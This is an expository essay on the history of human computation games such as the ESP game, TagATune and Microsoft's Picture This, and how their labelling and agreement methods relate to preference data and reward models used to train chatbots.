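# From Human Computation Games to Preference Data for AI Training

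## People as parts of a computation

In human computation, people carry out the steps of a computation that machines cannot yet do well. A program gives a person a small question, such as what a photograph shows or which of two paragraphs reads better, and combines the answer with many others. Computer scientists were already recruiting volunteers for this work over the web around 2000, and from 2003 they built games for it. Companies that train chatbots now rely on the same arrangement. People judge what a model has written, and their judgments influence what the model learns to write.

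The idea of using people as parts of a computation is older than the electronic computer. Law and von Ahn note in *Human Computation* (2011) that the word "computer" once meant a person who calculated for a living. Three astronomers calculated the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and in 1938 the Mathematical Tables Project employed more than 450 people with no skill in mathematics. The planners of such projects broke a formula into sums that anyone could do and wrote out every step on a sheet. Sometimes two people did the same calculation separately and a third compared the results. This precaution is now called redundancy, which means collecting several independent answers to one question and combining them. It suits arithmetic well because a sum has one answer and two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

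The present meaning of the term goes back to the 2005 doctoral thesis of Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He defined human computation as "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". Quinn and Bederson's 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, compared this with later definitions and found broad consensus on two conditions. The problem must be one that a computer might someday solve, and the system must direct the work. In their view, Wikipedia does not meet the second condition because its editors decide for themselves which articles to write. Because Wikipedia also has rules and protocols, Law and von Ahn treat control as a matter of degree. They place human computation near the end of the scale where designers specify what gets processed, by whom and how.

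Crowdsourcing often overlaps with human computation, but it is a different idea. An organiser who crowdsources a job takes it away from employees and offers it to the public through an open call. In human computation, people stand in for a machine, however they were recruited. A firm that invites the public to design its logo is crowdsourcing, but the designers are not doing human computation. A closed workforce hired through résumés and interviews can still do human computation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of 40 contractors whom the AI company OpenAI chose with the help of a screening test to write and judge answers for its models. Their work belongs to the same history as the games, although such a small, vetted team is hardly a crowd.

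### Where labels come from

Much of the demand for this work comes from machine learning. Nobody can write down rules that reliably pick out dogs in photographs, so programmers collect photographs and people's answers about what is in them. Each answer is called a label, and anyone who supplies one, for fun or for money, is a labeller. A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and the programmers then test the program on labelled photographs not used in training. Bad labels can therefore do harm in training and again in the test, which counts the program's output as correct when it repeats a labeller's mistake.

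Researchers traditionally had a few people carefully annotate examples by hand. That method does not scale to the 1.2 million training images in a 2010 image-recognition contest that Law and von Ahn describe.

One early response was to ask for volunteers. In 1999 David Stork, chief scientist of Ricoh Silicon Valley, set up the Open Mind Initiative, which gathered knowledge from ordinary web users for learning programs to use. He was interested in people's idle time, and estimated in Discover's *Common Sense on a Chip* that people in America alone had wasted 10 trillion mouse clicks on computer solitaire. One of the initiative's projects collected everyday facts that no computer had. Visitors might read that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, then type in what a reader would take for granted, such as that people with colds sneeze. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh,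 2002) reports that about 8,000 people had contributed some 400,000 items, or about 50 each. The scheme depended on goodwill, however, and volunteers could type anything. For a companion project about animals, the organisers wrote software to screen out poor entries.

The abstract of von Ahn's 2007 talk, again titled *Human Computation*, also begins with solitaire. It compares the billions of hours people spend on the game every year with the 7 million hours of labour that went into the Empire State Building and the 20 million that went into the Panama Canal. Von Ahn proposed using people's brains like the processors in a distributed system, with each handling a small share of a large computation, and listed training data for computers among the things they could produce. He acknowledged that people, unlike processors, need an incentive to take part. Most of the engineering in this field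 has gone into providing that incentive.

Designers have recruited crowds of labellers in three main ways. They can make the work entertaining, as in the ESP game, where two strangers score points for typing the same word about the same picture. They can make it a condition of access, as with reCAPTCHA, which required website visitors to type out words from scanned books. Or they can pay for it, as requesters do on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks.

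Each incentive has its own problem. Quinn and Bederson observe that few computational tasks turn easily into games that are fun to play. They write that money is probably the easiest way to recruit people, but it also gives them a reason to cheat to raise their rate of pay, and the anonymity of most online work makes dishonesty more likely. The visitor at a toll gate just wants to get past it. In all these systems the labeller wants points, entry or a few cents rather than a good label, so the designer has to make an honest answer the easiest way to get the reward. When the designer fails, the result is gaming, in which someone earns the reward without doing the work it was meant to encourage.

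### From labels to preferences

Training chatbots requires a further kind of label. A photograph of a dog has a short correct description, but a request for advice on a difficult letter to a landlord has many acceptable replies. Few people could write down in advance what makes one reply better than another, but most can read two replies and choose between them. This choice is a preference comparison, a judgment of which of two or more items is better. A rater is a labeller who compares the outputs of an AI model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that collecting good comparisons in large numbers can be slow and expensive.

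Raters cannot read everything a model writes in training, so developers train a second model to imitate them. This reward model takes a request and a reply and produces a number, which should be high where raters would approve. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability that raters will prefer the higher-scoring reply:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

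Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Reinforcement learning had long depended on reward functions that programmers wrote by hand; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes RLHF as replacing these with learned preference models. The judgments of a few dozen people can thus shape every answer a chatbot gives. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their version aligned the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. They did not claim that it captured human values more broadly.

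Preference comparisons do not clearly fit the definition of human computation in Quinn and Bederson's survey. They meet one condition, that the system directs the work, since the rater chooses neither the request nor the replies. The other condition, that a computer might someday solve the problem, is harder to apply. A machine can learn to read a smudged word as well as a person can. But if the question is what a particular person prefers, a machine can only predict the answer, and that person remains the authority on whether the prediction was right.

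### Effort, knowledge and right answers

Three questions about any label help to sort out the problems that follow: whether the labeller is trying, whether the labeller knows enough to answer correctly, and whether a right answer exists.

Better incentives or the threat of losing the job may improve the work of someone who clicks at random to finish sooner. But a conscientious worker who has never studied medicine may still be a poor judge of whether *Bordetella pertussis* is a bacterium. Law and von Ahn, from whom this example is adapted, note that a doctor would probably answer better and faster. Higher pay will not give the worker that knowledge, though it may attract someone who has it.

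Whether a question has a right answer depends on its wording and on the item being judged. A smudged word in an old book has a correct reading, because the printer set particular letters. "Which of these replies contains a false statement?" usually has a right answer too, although a rater might need hours to find it. "Which of these two poems is better?" may have none, in which case two careful, well-read people can disagree without either having made a mistake.

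When labels do not match, it is hard to tell from the labels alone whether a labeller was careless, did not know the answer, or faced a question with no right answer. A common remedy is for the requester to mix in test questions with known answers. Failing one shows that something is wrong with the labeller's work, but a single failure cannot distinguish carelessness from ignorance. Nobody can write a fair test question where no right answer exists.

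### Measuring agreement

Without an answer key, the usual check is to give the same items to two labellers and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can be badly misleading. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, gives an invented example in which one observer records "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects and "no" for the other 80, while a second observer records "no" every time. They agree on 80% of the subjects, even though the second observer's answers do not depend on the subjects at all.

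The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the labellers' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The observer who always records "no" scores 0, because chance alone would produce the full 80% agreement.

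Suppose two raters compare pairs of chatbot replies and pick the same one 73% of the time. If each picks the left-hand reply half the time, they would agree on 50% of the pairs by chance. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement above chance that they reached, is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. A widely used scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though according to the York page, the level to require depends on what the labels are for.

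Cohen's method estimates chance agreement from how often each labeller uses each category, so the estimate can differ from 50% even when there are only two options. In an example from Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), one labeller marks 30% of a set of utterances as statements and the rest as requests for information, while the other marks 40% as statements. Their chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so an observed agreement of 70% yields a kappa of only about 0.35. The effect is stronger when one category is much more common than the other. If both labellers call 95% of utterances statements, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. This makes kappas from different sets of items hard to compare.

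### Why agreement is not correctness

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't measure whether the raters are right, since two people agree on a yes-or-no item when both are right and also when both are wrong. Suppose that each item has a right answer and that two raters make mistakes independently, each being right with probability q. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals the earlier figure of 73% when q is about 0.84 or about 0.16. The raters could therefore be fairly accurate or usually wrong, and ruling out the second possibility requires some outside reason to trust them.

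Given that trust and independent errors, agreement is useful evidence, because the two good judges would both be wrong on fewer than 3% of items. The assumption of independence is the weak point. Two labellers who both believe that dolphins are fish will agree on every photograph of a dolphin, and adding a third who believes the same will make the label look more secure. Artstein and Poesio therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for valid labels, because observers may share a prejudice.

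Shared errors matter more when the labels are used to train a model. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, producing 200 versions that ranged from chance-level to perfect agreement. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. At lower levels of agreement, enough of these copied mistakes matched the corrupted test labels to make the network look more accurate than it was.

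Computational linguists at the time commonly treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof of quality. In the simulation, when the true pattern in the data was weak, misleadingly high scores could appear even with a kappa above 0.8. The exact thresholds are specific to the simulation, which used one feature and five labels, and real coders mix random and systematic mistakes. The mechanism is general, though, because learning algorithms look for regularities in data, including those created by a labeller's habits.

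Reidsma and Carletta recommend examining the items on which coders disagree to see whether the disagreements follow a pattern. This can reveal a habit that one coder has and the other lacks. A habit that both coders share produces agreement, so finding it requires comparing their labels with a known answer or with the labels of someone who does not share the habit.

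## The ESP game, 2003–2013

Von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, his colleague at Carnegie Mellon, put the ESP game online in August 2003. They wanted labels for most of the images on the web. Search engines could not tell what a picture showed, so they relied on its file name, caption and surrounding text, sometimes with odd results. Von Ahn and Dabbish's paper *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) reproduces a Google search for "car" whose first result was a map of Chicago stored as car.gif. The two expected people to label the web's images because the game was fun. They did not count on volunteers, and paying people to describe every image would have been extremely expensive.

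### How a round worked

A server started a new game every 30 seconds and paired the waiting players at random. Partners did not know each other's identity and could not communicate. Both saw the same image and typed as many words as they liked, without seeing each other's guesses. As soon as the same word appeared on both lists, the pair scored points and moved on to the next image. In one example, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", and the second types "handbag" and then "purse", so they match on "purse". A pair had two and a half minutes to get through 15 images and earned a large bonus for matching on all of them. They could skip a hard image only if both chose to pass.

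Players had instructions to "think like each other", hence the name ESP, which is short for extrasensory perception. They were never asked to describe the picture, but it was the only thing the partners had in common, so the easiest way to match was to type something related to it. Researchers call this arrangement, in which two people see the same item and the system rewards them when their answers match, output agreement. The planners of hand calculations had compared two people's results to catch mistakes, and von Ahn and Dabbish made getting matching results the goal of a game.

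Each word that a pair agreed on became a taboo word for that image, so that pairs would not keep matching on words like "man" or "dog". Later pairs saw the word listed beside the picture and could not use it, its singular or plural, or any phrase containing it. The list could grow to six words, and each addition pushed players towards more specific words. When pairs kept passing on an image, the server treated it as fully labelled and withdrew it for some months.

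Von Ahn and Dabbish also defined a good-label threshold, the number of pairs that had to agree on a word before the system stored it as a label and made it taboo. They mention 40 as a strict setting but ran the game with a threshold of one, so a single match between two strangers was enough to store a label. Later pairs had little opportunity to confirm or contradict that match because the word was then taboo.

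### Defences against cheating

Output agreement works only if partners cannot coordinate except through the image. Two friends on the telephone could match every time without looking at it. So could a crowd of strangers who had read on some website that everyone should type "a". Von Ahn and Dabbish thought that random pairing among hundreds or thousands of players made this unlikely to succeed, but they took several precautions:

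- The wait of up to 30 seconds before pairing made it harder for friends to land in the same game by logging in together.
- The server recorded each player's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and required partners to have different ones. This made it harder for people to play with themselves.
- The operators could watch how long pairs took to agree. A sharp fall in the average would suggest that many players were following a shared strategy.
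- If that happened, the server could replace human partners with recordings of earlier games. A recording repeats the guesses that a past player made about the same image, so it cannot follow a strategy that players have agreed on since.

The recordings had an everyday use too, because they let someone play when nobody else was online.

Von Ahn and Dabbish sketched a stronger defence that combined two rules. The first would make each matched word taboo for the rest of the session, so typing "a" would work only once. Players could still agree to type "one" for the first image, "two" for the second and so on. The second rule, a threshold above one, would keep out most of these labels, because several pairs of cheats would have to see the same image in the same position. The game lacked this protection because its threshold was one. In *Input-Agreement* (2009), Law and von Ahn mention test questions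 as another common countermeasure.

### The first four months

By 10 December 2003, 13,630 people had played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, or about four per image. More than 80% of the players came back on another day, and 33 people played over 1,000 games each, which takes more than 50 hours.

The average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that at this rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could give one label to each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. They considered 5,000 a modest number because they had found more than 100,000 people playing on each of several gaming sites on a weekday afternoon. The ESP game had far fewer players than the calculation assumed. About two pairs playing without a break could have produced its four-month total, while the calculation required 2,500 pairs. The game kept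 growing, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 people had played by July 2008 and had produced over 50 million labels.

Players wanted points, so von Ahn and Dabbish had to show that the words they matched on described the pictures. They ran three checks:

- They picked ten labels at random from those attached to more than eight images, including "car", "dog" and "smiling", and looked at the images that each one retrieved. Every image fitted its label.
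- They asked 15 people who had not played during the trial to type six words describing each of 20 images. For every image, at least five of the six labels from the game also appeared in somebody's description, and the three words that people typed most often were all among the game's labels.
- They showed 15 other people 20 images, each with the first six words that players had agreed on. On average these judges would have used 5.1 of the six words, or 85%, to describe the image to someone who could not see it. They thought that 0.1 of the six, or 1.7%, had nothing to do with it.

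These results are good evidence that players typed relevant words, although the samples were small and somewhat favourable. The images for the second and third checks came from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels, so images that players struggled to label could not be selected. None of the checks measured how much a label added to the others, so an image labelled "man", "guy" and "person" would have passed all three.

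### Google Image Labeler

In the summer of 2006 von Ahn gave a talk at Google. According to Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* (2006), he said that 5,000 people playing at once could label every image in the company's index in two months. About a month later Google released its own version, Google Image Labeler. Messina (2006) quotes von Ahn confirming that the company had licensed his game. Each pair of players had 90 seconds to label as many images as they could. In *Google Image Labeler Game*, a post on his blog, the Google engineer Matt Cutts jokingly begged readers to stay away from the game because it was so hard to stop playing.

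In the comments under his post, some players described strange partners. One reported that people were typing "carcinoma", "accretion" and "bequeathing" for images that had nothing to do with those words. Another had seen "diphosphonate" among the off-limits words, Google's name for taboo words, which suggests that an earlier pair had matched on it. After several obvious guesses had failed, a third player tried pasting in a list of seven of the odd words and matched on "bequeathing". The partner's guesses had been "bequeathing", "yellow" and "stamp".

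The commenters disagreed about where the words came from. Some blamed spammers who wanted to attach terms with high advertising prices to images. Others suspected that Google was using automated partners, or that its software replaced misspelled words with random ones. One thought the words were a rendezvous strategy that let players match without looking at the picture. Google did not explain the words in the thread, and a single reported match is weak evidence of how often the trick worked. But whatever the list's origin, players who knew it could clearly use it to match. It was also easy to learn, because the results page showed each player what the partner had typed. Von Ahn and Dabbish had imagined cheats publishing a strategy on a popular website, but in Google's version a player could learn one from a partner and try it with someone else in the next game.

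Other complaints concerned people who played by the rules. On the forum WebmasterWorld (2006), a player who had recognised Pope Benedict XVI got no match until trying the single word "pope", even though earlier guesses had included it in longer phrases. On the same forum, riospace (2006) noticed in *Google Image Labeler* that regular players drifted towards the least descriptive word. For a picture of Angelina Jolie they typed "women", because it was quicker and led to a higher score. A commenter on Cutts's blog made the same point about colours, saying that both players would choose "green" for a lawn.

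None of the precautions against cheating could help here, because these players had no secret agreement and their labels were correct. They had worked out which correct words were most likely to match.

### A program that never saw the picture

*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) measured how obvious the labels had become, using about 14,500 images from Google's version. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", as did 68% of the 85 labelled "clouds" with "sky". Colours made up more than a tenth of all taboo words. The paper attributed these patterns to the scoring. A player who recognises an oak gains nothing by typing "oak" if the partner is more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green". The paper also questioned how much a search engine gains from correctly labelling one more image "car", given that Microsoft's image search already returned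 150 million results for that word.

They then wrote a program that played without any access to the picture. Its only clues were the taboo words. To guess what players would type next, it used a method called naive Bayes, which gives each candidate word *t* a score:

score(*t*) = P(*t*) × P(first taboo word | *t*) × P(second taboo word | *t*) × …

P(*t*) is how often *t* occurs among all labels. Each other term is the share of images labeled *t* that had already received a given taboo word. The method is "naive" because it treats the taboo words as independent once *t* is given. This assumption is false for pairs like "car" and "suv", but it lets the program use only simple counts. Robertson and colleagues also blended each share with the taboo word's overall frequency, so that a combination missing from the data did not reduce a score to zero.

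Suppose, for illustration, that "truck" makes up 1% of all labels and "flower" 2%, and that the only taboo word is "car". If 30% of the images labelled "truck" had already received the label "car", "truck" scores 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. If only 1% of the images labelled "flower" had, "flower" scores 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The program would rate "truck" as 15 times more likely, even though "flower" is the more common label. In one real round with the taboo words "car" and "suv", the program guessed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched.

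Robertson and colleagues tested the program in 205 games on Google Image Labeler, slowing its typing to roughly human speed. It matched its human partner on 69% of all 1,335 images and on 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten images without taboo words, so nearly all of its success depended on the taboo list, which was meant to make the game harder. Matches also came early, typically on the human's second word.

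The result shows that a computer could have guessed many of the labels from those it already had, so people weren't needed to supply them. It does not show that the labels were wrong. Robertson and colleagues also used the same data to measure how surprising each word was in bits, as −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability that their model gave it. A word with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. The first label that an image received carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth only 7.5, because earlier labels made later ones easier to predict. Within a single player's list of guesses, the average rose from 8.7 bits for the first guess to 11.7 for the fifth and later ones. Players did think of less obvious words when they had to keep guessing, but a round ended at the first match.

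Google had already tried to encourage better words by awarding 50 to 150 points per match, depending on how specific the word was. Robertson and colleagues thought this range too narrow and objected that the scoring ignored context. For example, "red" adds less to an image already labelled "sunset" and "sky" than to one labelled "face" and "nose". They proposed making the points proportional to −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for the word, so that less predictable words would earn more. Designers could then truthfully tell players that the aim was to beat the machine. The researchers also proposed making common words count only after a delay of perhaps ten seconds, and hiding the taboo words while awarding no points for matching one.

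They did not try any of these schemes on players. Rewarding surprising labels is risky in a game that people were already trying to cheat. Two players who shared a list of odd words, such as "bequeathing" for a postage stamp, would score higher than two who looked carefully at the picture, until the model had enough examples of the trick to predict those words. The same difficulty arises in peer prediction, the study of payment rules that compare people's answers when no answer key exists.

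Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don't Look Here*, tested one way of hiding taboo words. Google's game, which ran from 2006 to 2011, had already closed. Forty volunteers, mostly from a technology company and a technical high school, played with 15 images. Half saw the taboo words from the start, while the rest learned that a word was taboo only if they typed it. Bodoff and Vaknin used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to score how closely related pairs of words were. Guesses were closer to the taboo words when players could see them, with an average similarity of 0.21 against 0.18. The labels collected for each image were also more alike when the taboo words were visible, at 0.24 against 0.17.

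A rule meant to add variety was therefore also limiting it. Bodoff and Vaknin propose that a word people must avoid still brings related words to mind, but they acknowledge that players may instead have deliberately used the list as a hint about what a partner would type next. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its first comparison is also less secure than it looks, because it treats some 570 combinations of player and image as independent when only 40 people produced them. Still, if human guesses cluster around the visible taboo words, that would help explain why a program could do so well using only those words.

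### Why common words win

Players' complaints and the image-blind program both suggested a problem with the scoring. Shaili Jain and David Parkes asked whether players typed common words merely out of habit or because it was the best strategy for earning points. Their model covers a single image, with a set of relevant words ranked from most to least common. Each player privately chooses low or high effort. A low-effort player thinks of a fixed number of words from the common end of the ranking, while a high-effort player thinks of the same number from the whole set. In both cases, more common words are more likely to come to mind. Each player then chooses the order in which to type the words they thought of.

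The position of a match depends on the slower partner. Suppose one player types "tree", "oak", "leaf" and the other types "green", "tree", "oak". They match on "tree" at position two, when the second player types it, before they can match on "oak" at position three.

Because every match in the original game earned the same points and time was short, Jain and Parkes assumed that players cared only about matching as early as possible. They proved that, for every distribution of word frequencies, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose low effort and type their most common words first, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A player who departs from this strategy does strictly worse unless all the words are equally common.

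In their proof, Jain and Parkes take any list that a high-effort player might think of and replace each rare word with another word drawn from the common ones. If both players type common words first, the new list is at least as likely as the old one to produce a match by any given position. They show that doing this to all the high-effort lists yields low-effort lists in exactly the proportions in which a low-effort player would think of them. Low effort therefore gives better odds of an early match, so a player should choose it whichever level the partner has chosen.

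In this model, players do not mind high effort. They avoid it because rare words are less likely to match, so the result does not depend on laziness. Conscientious players who wanted to score would still have entered common words like "green" and "man".

In the second version of their model, Jain and Parkes assumed that players prefer to match on the rarest word possible and do not care how long it takes, as they might if rare words earned more points and time were plentiful. If both players have chosen the same level of effort, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium, and it never leads to a match on a more common word than typing common words first would.

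Getting players to make an effort is harder. Low effort remains an equilibrium for every distribution of word frequencies, because someone whose partner only thinks of common words gains nothing by thinking of rare ones. High effort can become an equilibrium too, if the points rise steeply enough to make up for the lower chance of a match. For any two neighbouring words in the ranking, it is enough that

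points for the rarer word / points for the commoner word ≥ P(partner has the commoner word) / P(partner has the rarer word)

If a partner is twice as likely to think of "tree" as of "oak", then "oak" should be worth at least twice as many points. Word frequencies in English roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. Jain and Parkes found that, under this distribution, it is enough to raise the score by a constant number of points from each word to the next. The tenth word would then be worth ten times as much as the first, whereas Google's top score was only three times its lowest.

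Even with such a scale, players could remain stuck in the low-effort equilibrium. The theorem shows that two players who both make an effort have no reason to stop, but it doesn't explain how they would start. A designer would also need to know in advance the relevant words and their ranking, which the game is supposed to reveal. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some of the points later, once further play has revealed more of the words.

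The model leaves out several features of the real game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (Jain and Parkes, 2008), the earlier version of the analysis, states that it does not include taboo words, the main device for steering players away from common words. Players in the model agree on which words are more common, choose their effort once per image and do not learn from earlier rounds. Every word available to them is assumed to be relevant to the picture, which rules out "bequeathing". The model therefore explains why honest players chose common words, but it cannot show whether awarding more points for rare words would attract cheats.

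### TagATune and a different question

Other designers soon adopted output agreement, including for games that collected preferences, but it did not suit every kind of material. Law and von Ahn tried it on sound in a 2007 prototype of TagATune. Two players heard the same 30-second clip and had to type the same description. They chose to pass 36% of the time, and 54 participants in a user study rated the game only 3.4 out of 5 on average for enjoyment. Players often described the same sound in different words, such as "cars on a street" and "traffic". Music caused similar problems because a listener might describe its mood, its genre or a scene it brought to mind. The players' only good strategy was to type something as general as "music".

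Law and von Ahn replaced the task in a new version of TagATune, which opened in May 2008. Each player heard a clip and typed descriptions that the partner could read. The players had to decide whether their clips were the same, and they scored only if both were right. This design became known as input agreement, because players have to work out whether their inputs match. They no longer had to type the same word, so a longer or more unusual description could help them instead of slowing them down.

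Over the first seven months, 14,224 people played 439,760 rounds and passed on 0.5% of them. Comparing this with the prototype's 36% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the prototype used only sound effects and other recorded noises, which are often hard to recognise, while about two-thirds of the clips in the new game were music. Players also had less reason to pass in the new game, since they could guess "same" or "different" even if they had no idea. Better evidence that the descriptions worked is that both partners guessed correctly in 80% of the rounds in which both voted, compared with the 25% expected if each had guessed at random.

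The new design also made cheating less useful. In the ESP game, two players could pass the only test by agreeing to type "a". In TagATune, players had to vote correctly on whether their clips were the same, and only the server had the answer. They could easily agree on a vote, but they needed information about each other's clips to get it right. Law and von Ahn argue that honest description was therefore the best way to win, so they could let the players communicate freely.

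Players used that freedom to tell each other in the description box how they were going to vote, and "same" and "diff" became two of the 15 most common labels, with more than 11,000 uses each. Law and von Ahn still used agreement between players to sort good labels from bad, but they now did so after the game, calling a label verified if at least two players had given it to the same clip. To test the labels, they hired people on Mechanical Turk to judge those of 20 clips, asking the same two questions as in the ESP game's manual check. They kept the answers of the 80 people who had spent long enough to listen to every clip. These judges considered 78% of the verified labels useful and 17% unrelated to the music. For labels that only one player had given, the figures were 52% and 37%. Law and von Ahn attribute most of the unrelated verified labels to words like "same" and "diff", which they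 had left in for the test and which are easy to filter out.

Players still used obvious words. The most common label was "classical", with 37,781 uses, followed by "guitar" and "piano". The server chose clips at random, and one broad word is often enough to tell a string quartet from a techno track. Similar clips would force players to be more specific, so Law and von Ahn added a bonus round in which players heard three clips and picked the one most different from the others. They planned to use the answers to find pairs of clips harder to tell apart.

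## Games that collected preferences, 2008–2009

Labels from the ESP game helped search engines find pictures of dogs but were little help in ranking them, because thousands of pictures might all carry the label "dog". From 2008, designers at Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft and Yahoo built games in which players compared items instead of describing them. Microsoft's game collected about 18 million preferences in 34 days, about eight years before researchers began training deep reinforcement learning systems on human comparisons in 2017.

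### Guessing a stranger's taste

Matchin was one of four new games on gwap.com, a site von Ahn opened in May 2008. According to *Games With a Purpose*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, Matchin was eventually meant to let image searches rank pictures by how good they look. Von Ahn and Severin Hacker, a graduate student, showed two players the same pair of images and asked each to click the one their partner would prefer. Law and von Ahn explain that players scored when their votes matched, and that the votes could be combined into a ranking of all the images. Matchin was an output-agreement game in which players clicked instead of typing a word. Tens of thousands of players made millions of judgments.

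When a game asks players to predict which picture their partner will choose, an honest answer gives them the best chance of earning points. If it asks which picture they like themselves and gives them points for matching, anyone with unusual taste has a reason to lie.

But a prediction measures something different from a preference. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a photograph of a sunset to one of a bridge, and that everyone knows this. People would split 60 to 40 if asked for their own preference, but they should all choose the sunset if asked what a stranger would prefer, because that answer is more likely to be right. The sunset comes first either way, but the predictions don't show that 40% of people prefer the bridge.

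Real players do not know the percentages, so their votes reflect what they believe about popular taste. Two players who think strangers always like kittens will match on the kitten even if both would rather look at the bridge. *The Role of Game Theory in Human Computation Systems* (Jain and Parkes, 2009) describes earlier work that treated matching games as coordination games, in which each player does best by doing what the other does. In such a game, a player's own taste matters only as a clue to the partner's choice.

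Hacker and von Ahn found that they could still predict a player's gender from choices between specially selected images. Either men and women had different ideas about what strangers like, or some players voted for the picture they themselves liked.

Asking people about their own taste does not guarantee clean data either. Altwaijry and Belongie, in *Relative Ranking of Facial Attractiveness*, later paid 60 workers on Mechanical Turk to sort photographs of 200 women's faces by attractiveness, which took about four hours. They asked 30 of the workers to do it twice. The average agreement between a worker's two orderings was 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so a typical worker put only about two-thirds of the pairs in the same order both times. Some workers may have sorted the faces carelessly for the money. Others may have had no settled order of preference among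 200 faces, in which case trying harder would not have made them consistent.

### How Picture This worked

Microsoft wanted to know which images people considered the best results for a search. *Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009) explains why search companies' existing data fell short. Professional editors graded results, but one editor cannot know what everyone who types an ambiguous query wants. Clicks came from the searchers themselves but depended on where the engine had placed each result, and nobody could click an image that the engine had not shown. Microsoft could move doubtful images to the top of its search results to see whether anyone clicked them, but this risked driving users to another search engine, whereas a game could show any images in any order.

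In Picture This, two players, paired at random, saw a query such as "microphone" and the same small set of images, and each clicked the image that best matched the query. Unlike Matchin, the game asked for the player's own opinion, but it also rewarded players only when they agreed. Bennett and colleagues reasoned that giving an honest opinion was a good way to agree with a partner. That is true for players with typical taste, but players who know their taste is unusual would do better to guess what their partner will choose.

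A game began with three images. If the players agreed, each earned as many points as there were images, and the next round had one more image, up to nine. If they disagreed, they earned nothing and the next round had one fewer, down to two. Play ended after two minutes or at 100 points. Signed-in players could exchange their points for T-shirts, music, software and computer hardware.

The game used 427 queries and drew the images for each from the top 50 results of Live Image Search, Microsoft's search engine. The software chose the images at random in about a third of rounds. In the rest, it chose images that had won similar shares of their earlier rounds, because a choice between closely matched images is more informative than one with an obvious winner.

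When no human partner appeared within a few seconds, a program took the partner's place and favoured images that had done well so far. A player facing it therefore earned points for agreeing with the current ranking, which encouraged conventional choices. Recordings of old games, which the ESP game had used, would not have worked because the better of two images might be a bad choice from a larger set.

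Each click produced several preferences, because picking one image out of four meant preferring it to the other three. Bennett and colleagues also added an imaginary "neutral" image to every set. A chosen image ranked above the neutral one. The neutral one ranked above any image that a player flagged as bad, or above every image in the set if the player clicked "no good image". A pick from four images therefore normally counted as four preferences. The players' 18 million preferences came from about 5.2 million choices. The number of choices is a better measure of how much judgment the players contributed, because one careless click could produce several wrong preferences.

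*Picture This* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009), a short workshop paper, reported that the game had been in public use for about a year and that other researchers could use its preference data.

### Protecting the prizes

Players had a reason to cheat because points could buy real goods, and the site had discussion boards devoted to cheating at its games. Bennett and colleagues designed each defence to counter a particular trick.

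Random pairing kept accomplices apart, as in the ESP game, but a cheat could still start several programs at once and hope that two of them were paired. The rules also let partners stay together for another game if both wished, so accomplices who did meet could keep playing together.

**Shuffling the images** made always clicking the first one no better than clicking at random, because the two partners saw the same images in different random orders. It also improved the data from honest but lazy players. If someone favours the left-hand image, shuffling spreads those clicks evenly over all the images, which turns a systematic mistake into a random one. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation showed that random mistakes do much less harm to a model trained on the labels.

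Players earned **no points for choosing "no good image"**. This closed another loophole, because the option was the same for both players however the images were arranged, and they could otherwise have matched every time by choosing it. But the rule also meant that a player who thought every image was poor did better to pick one and hope for a match. Players chose "no good image" in fewer than 1% of cases. Many sets may have contained a good image, since the images came from the top results of a working search engine, but the scoring makes it impossible to tell.

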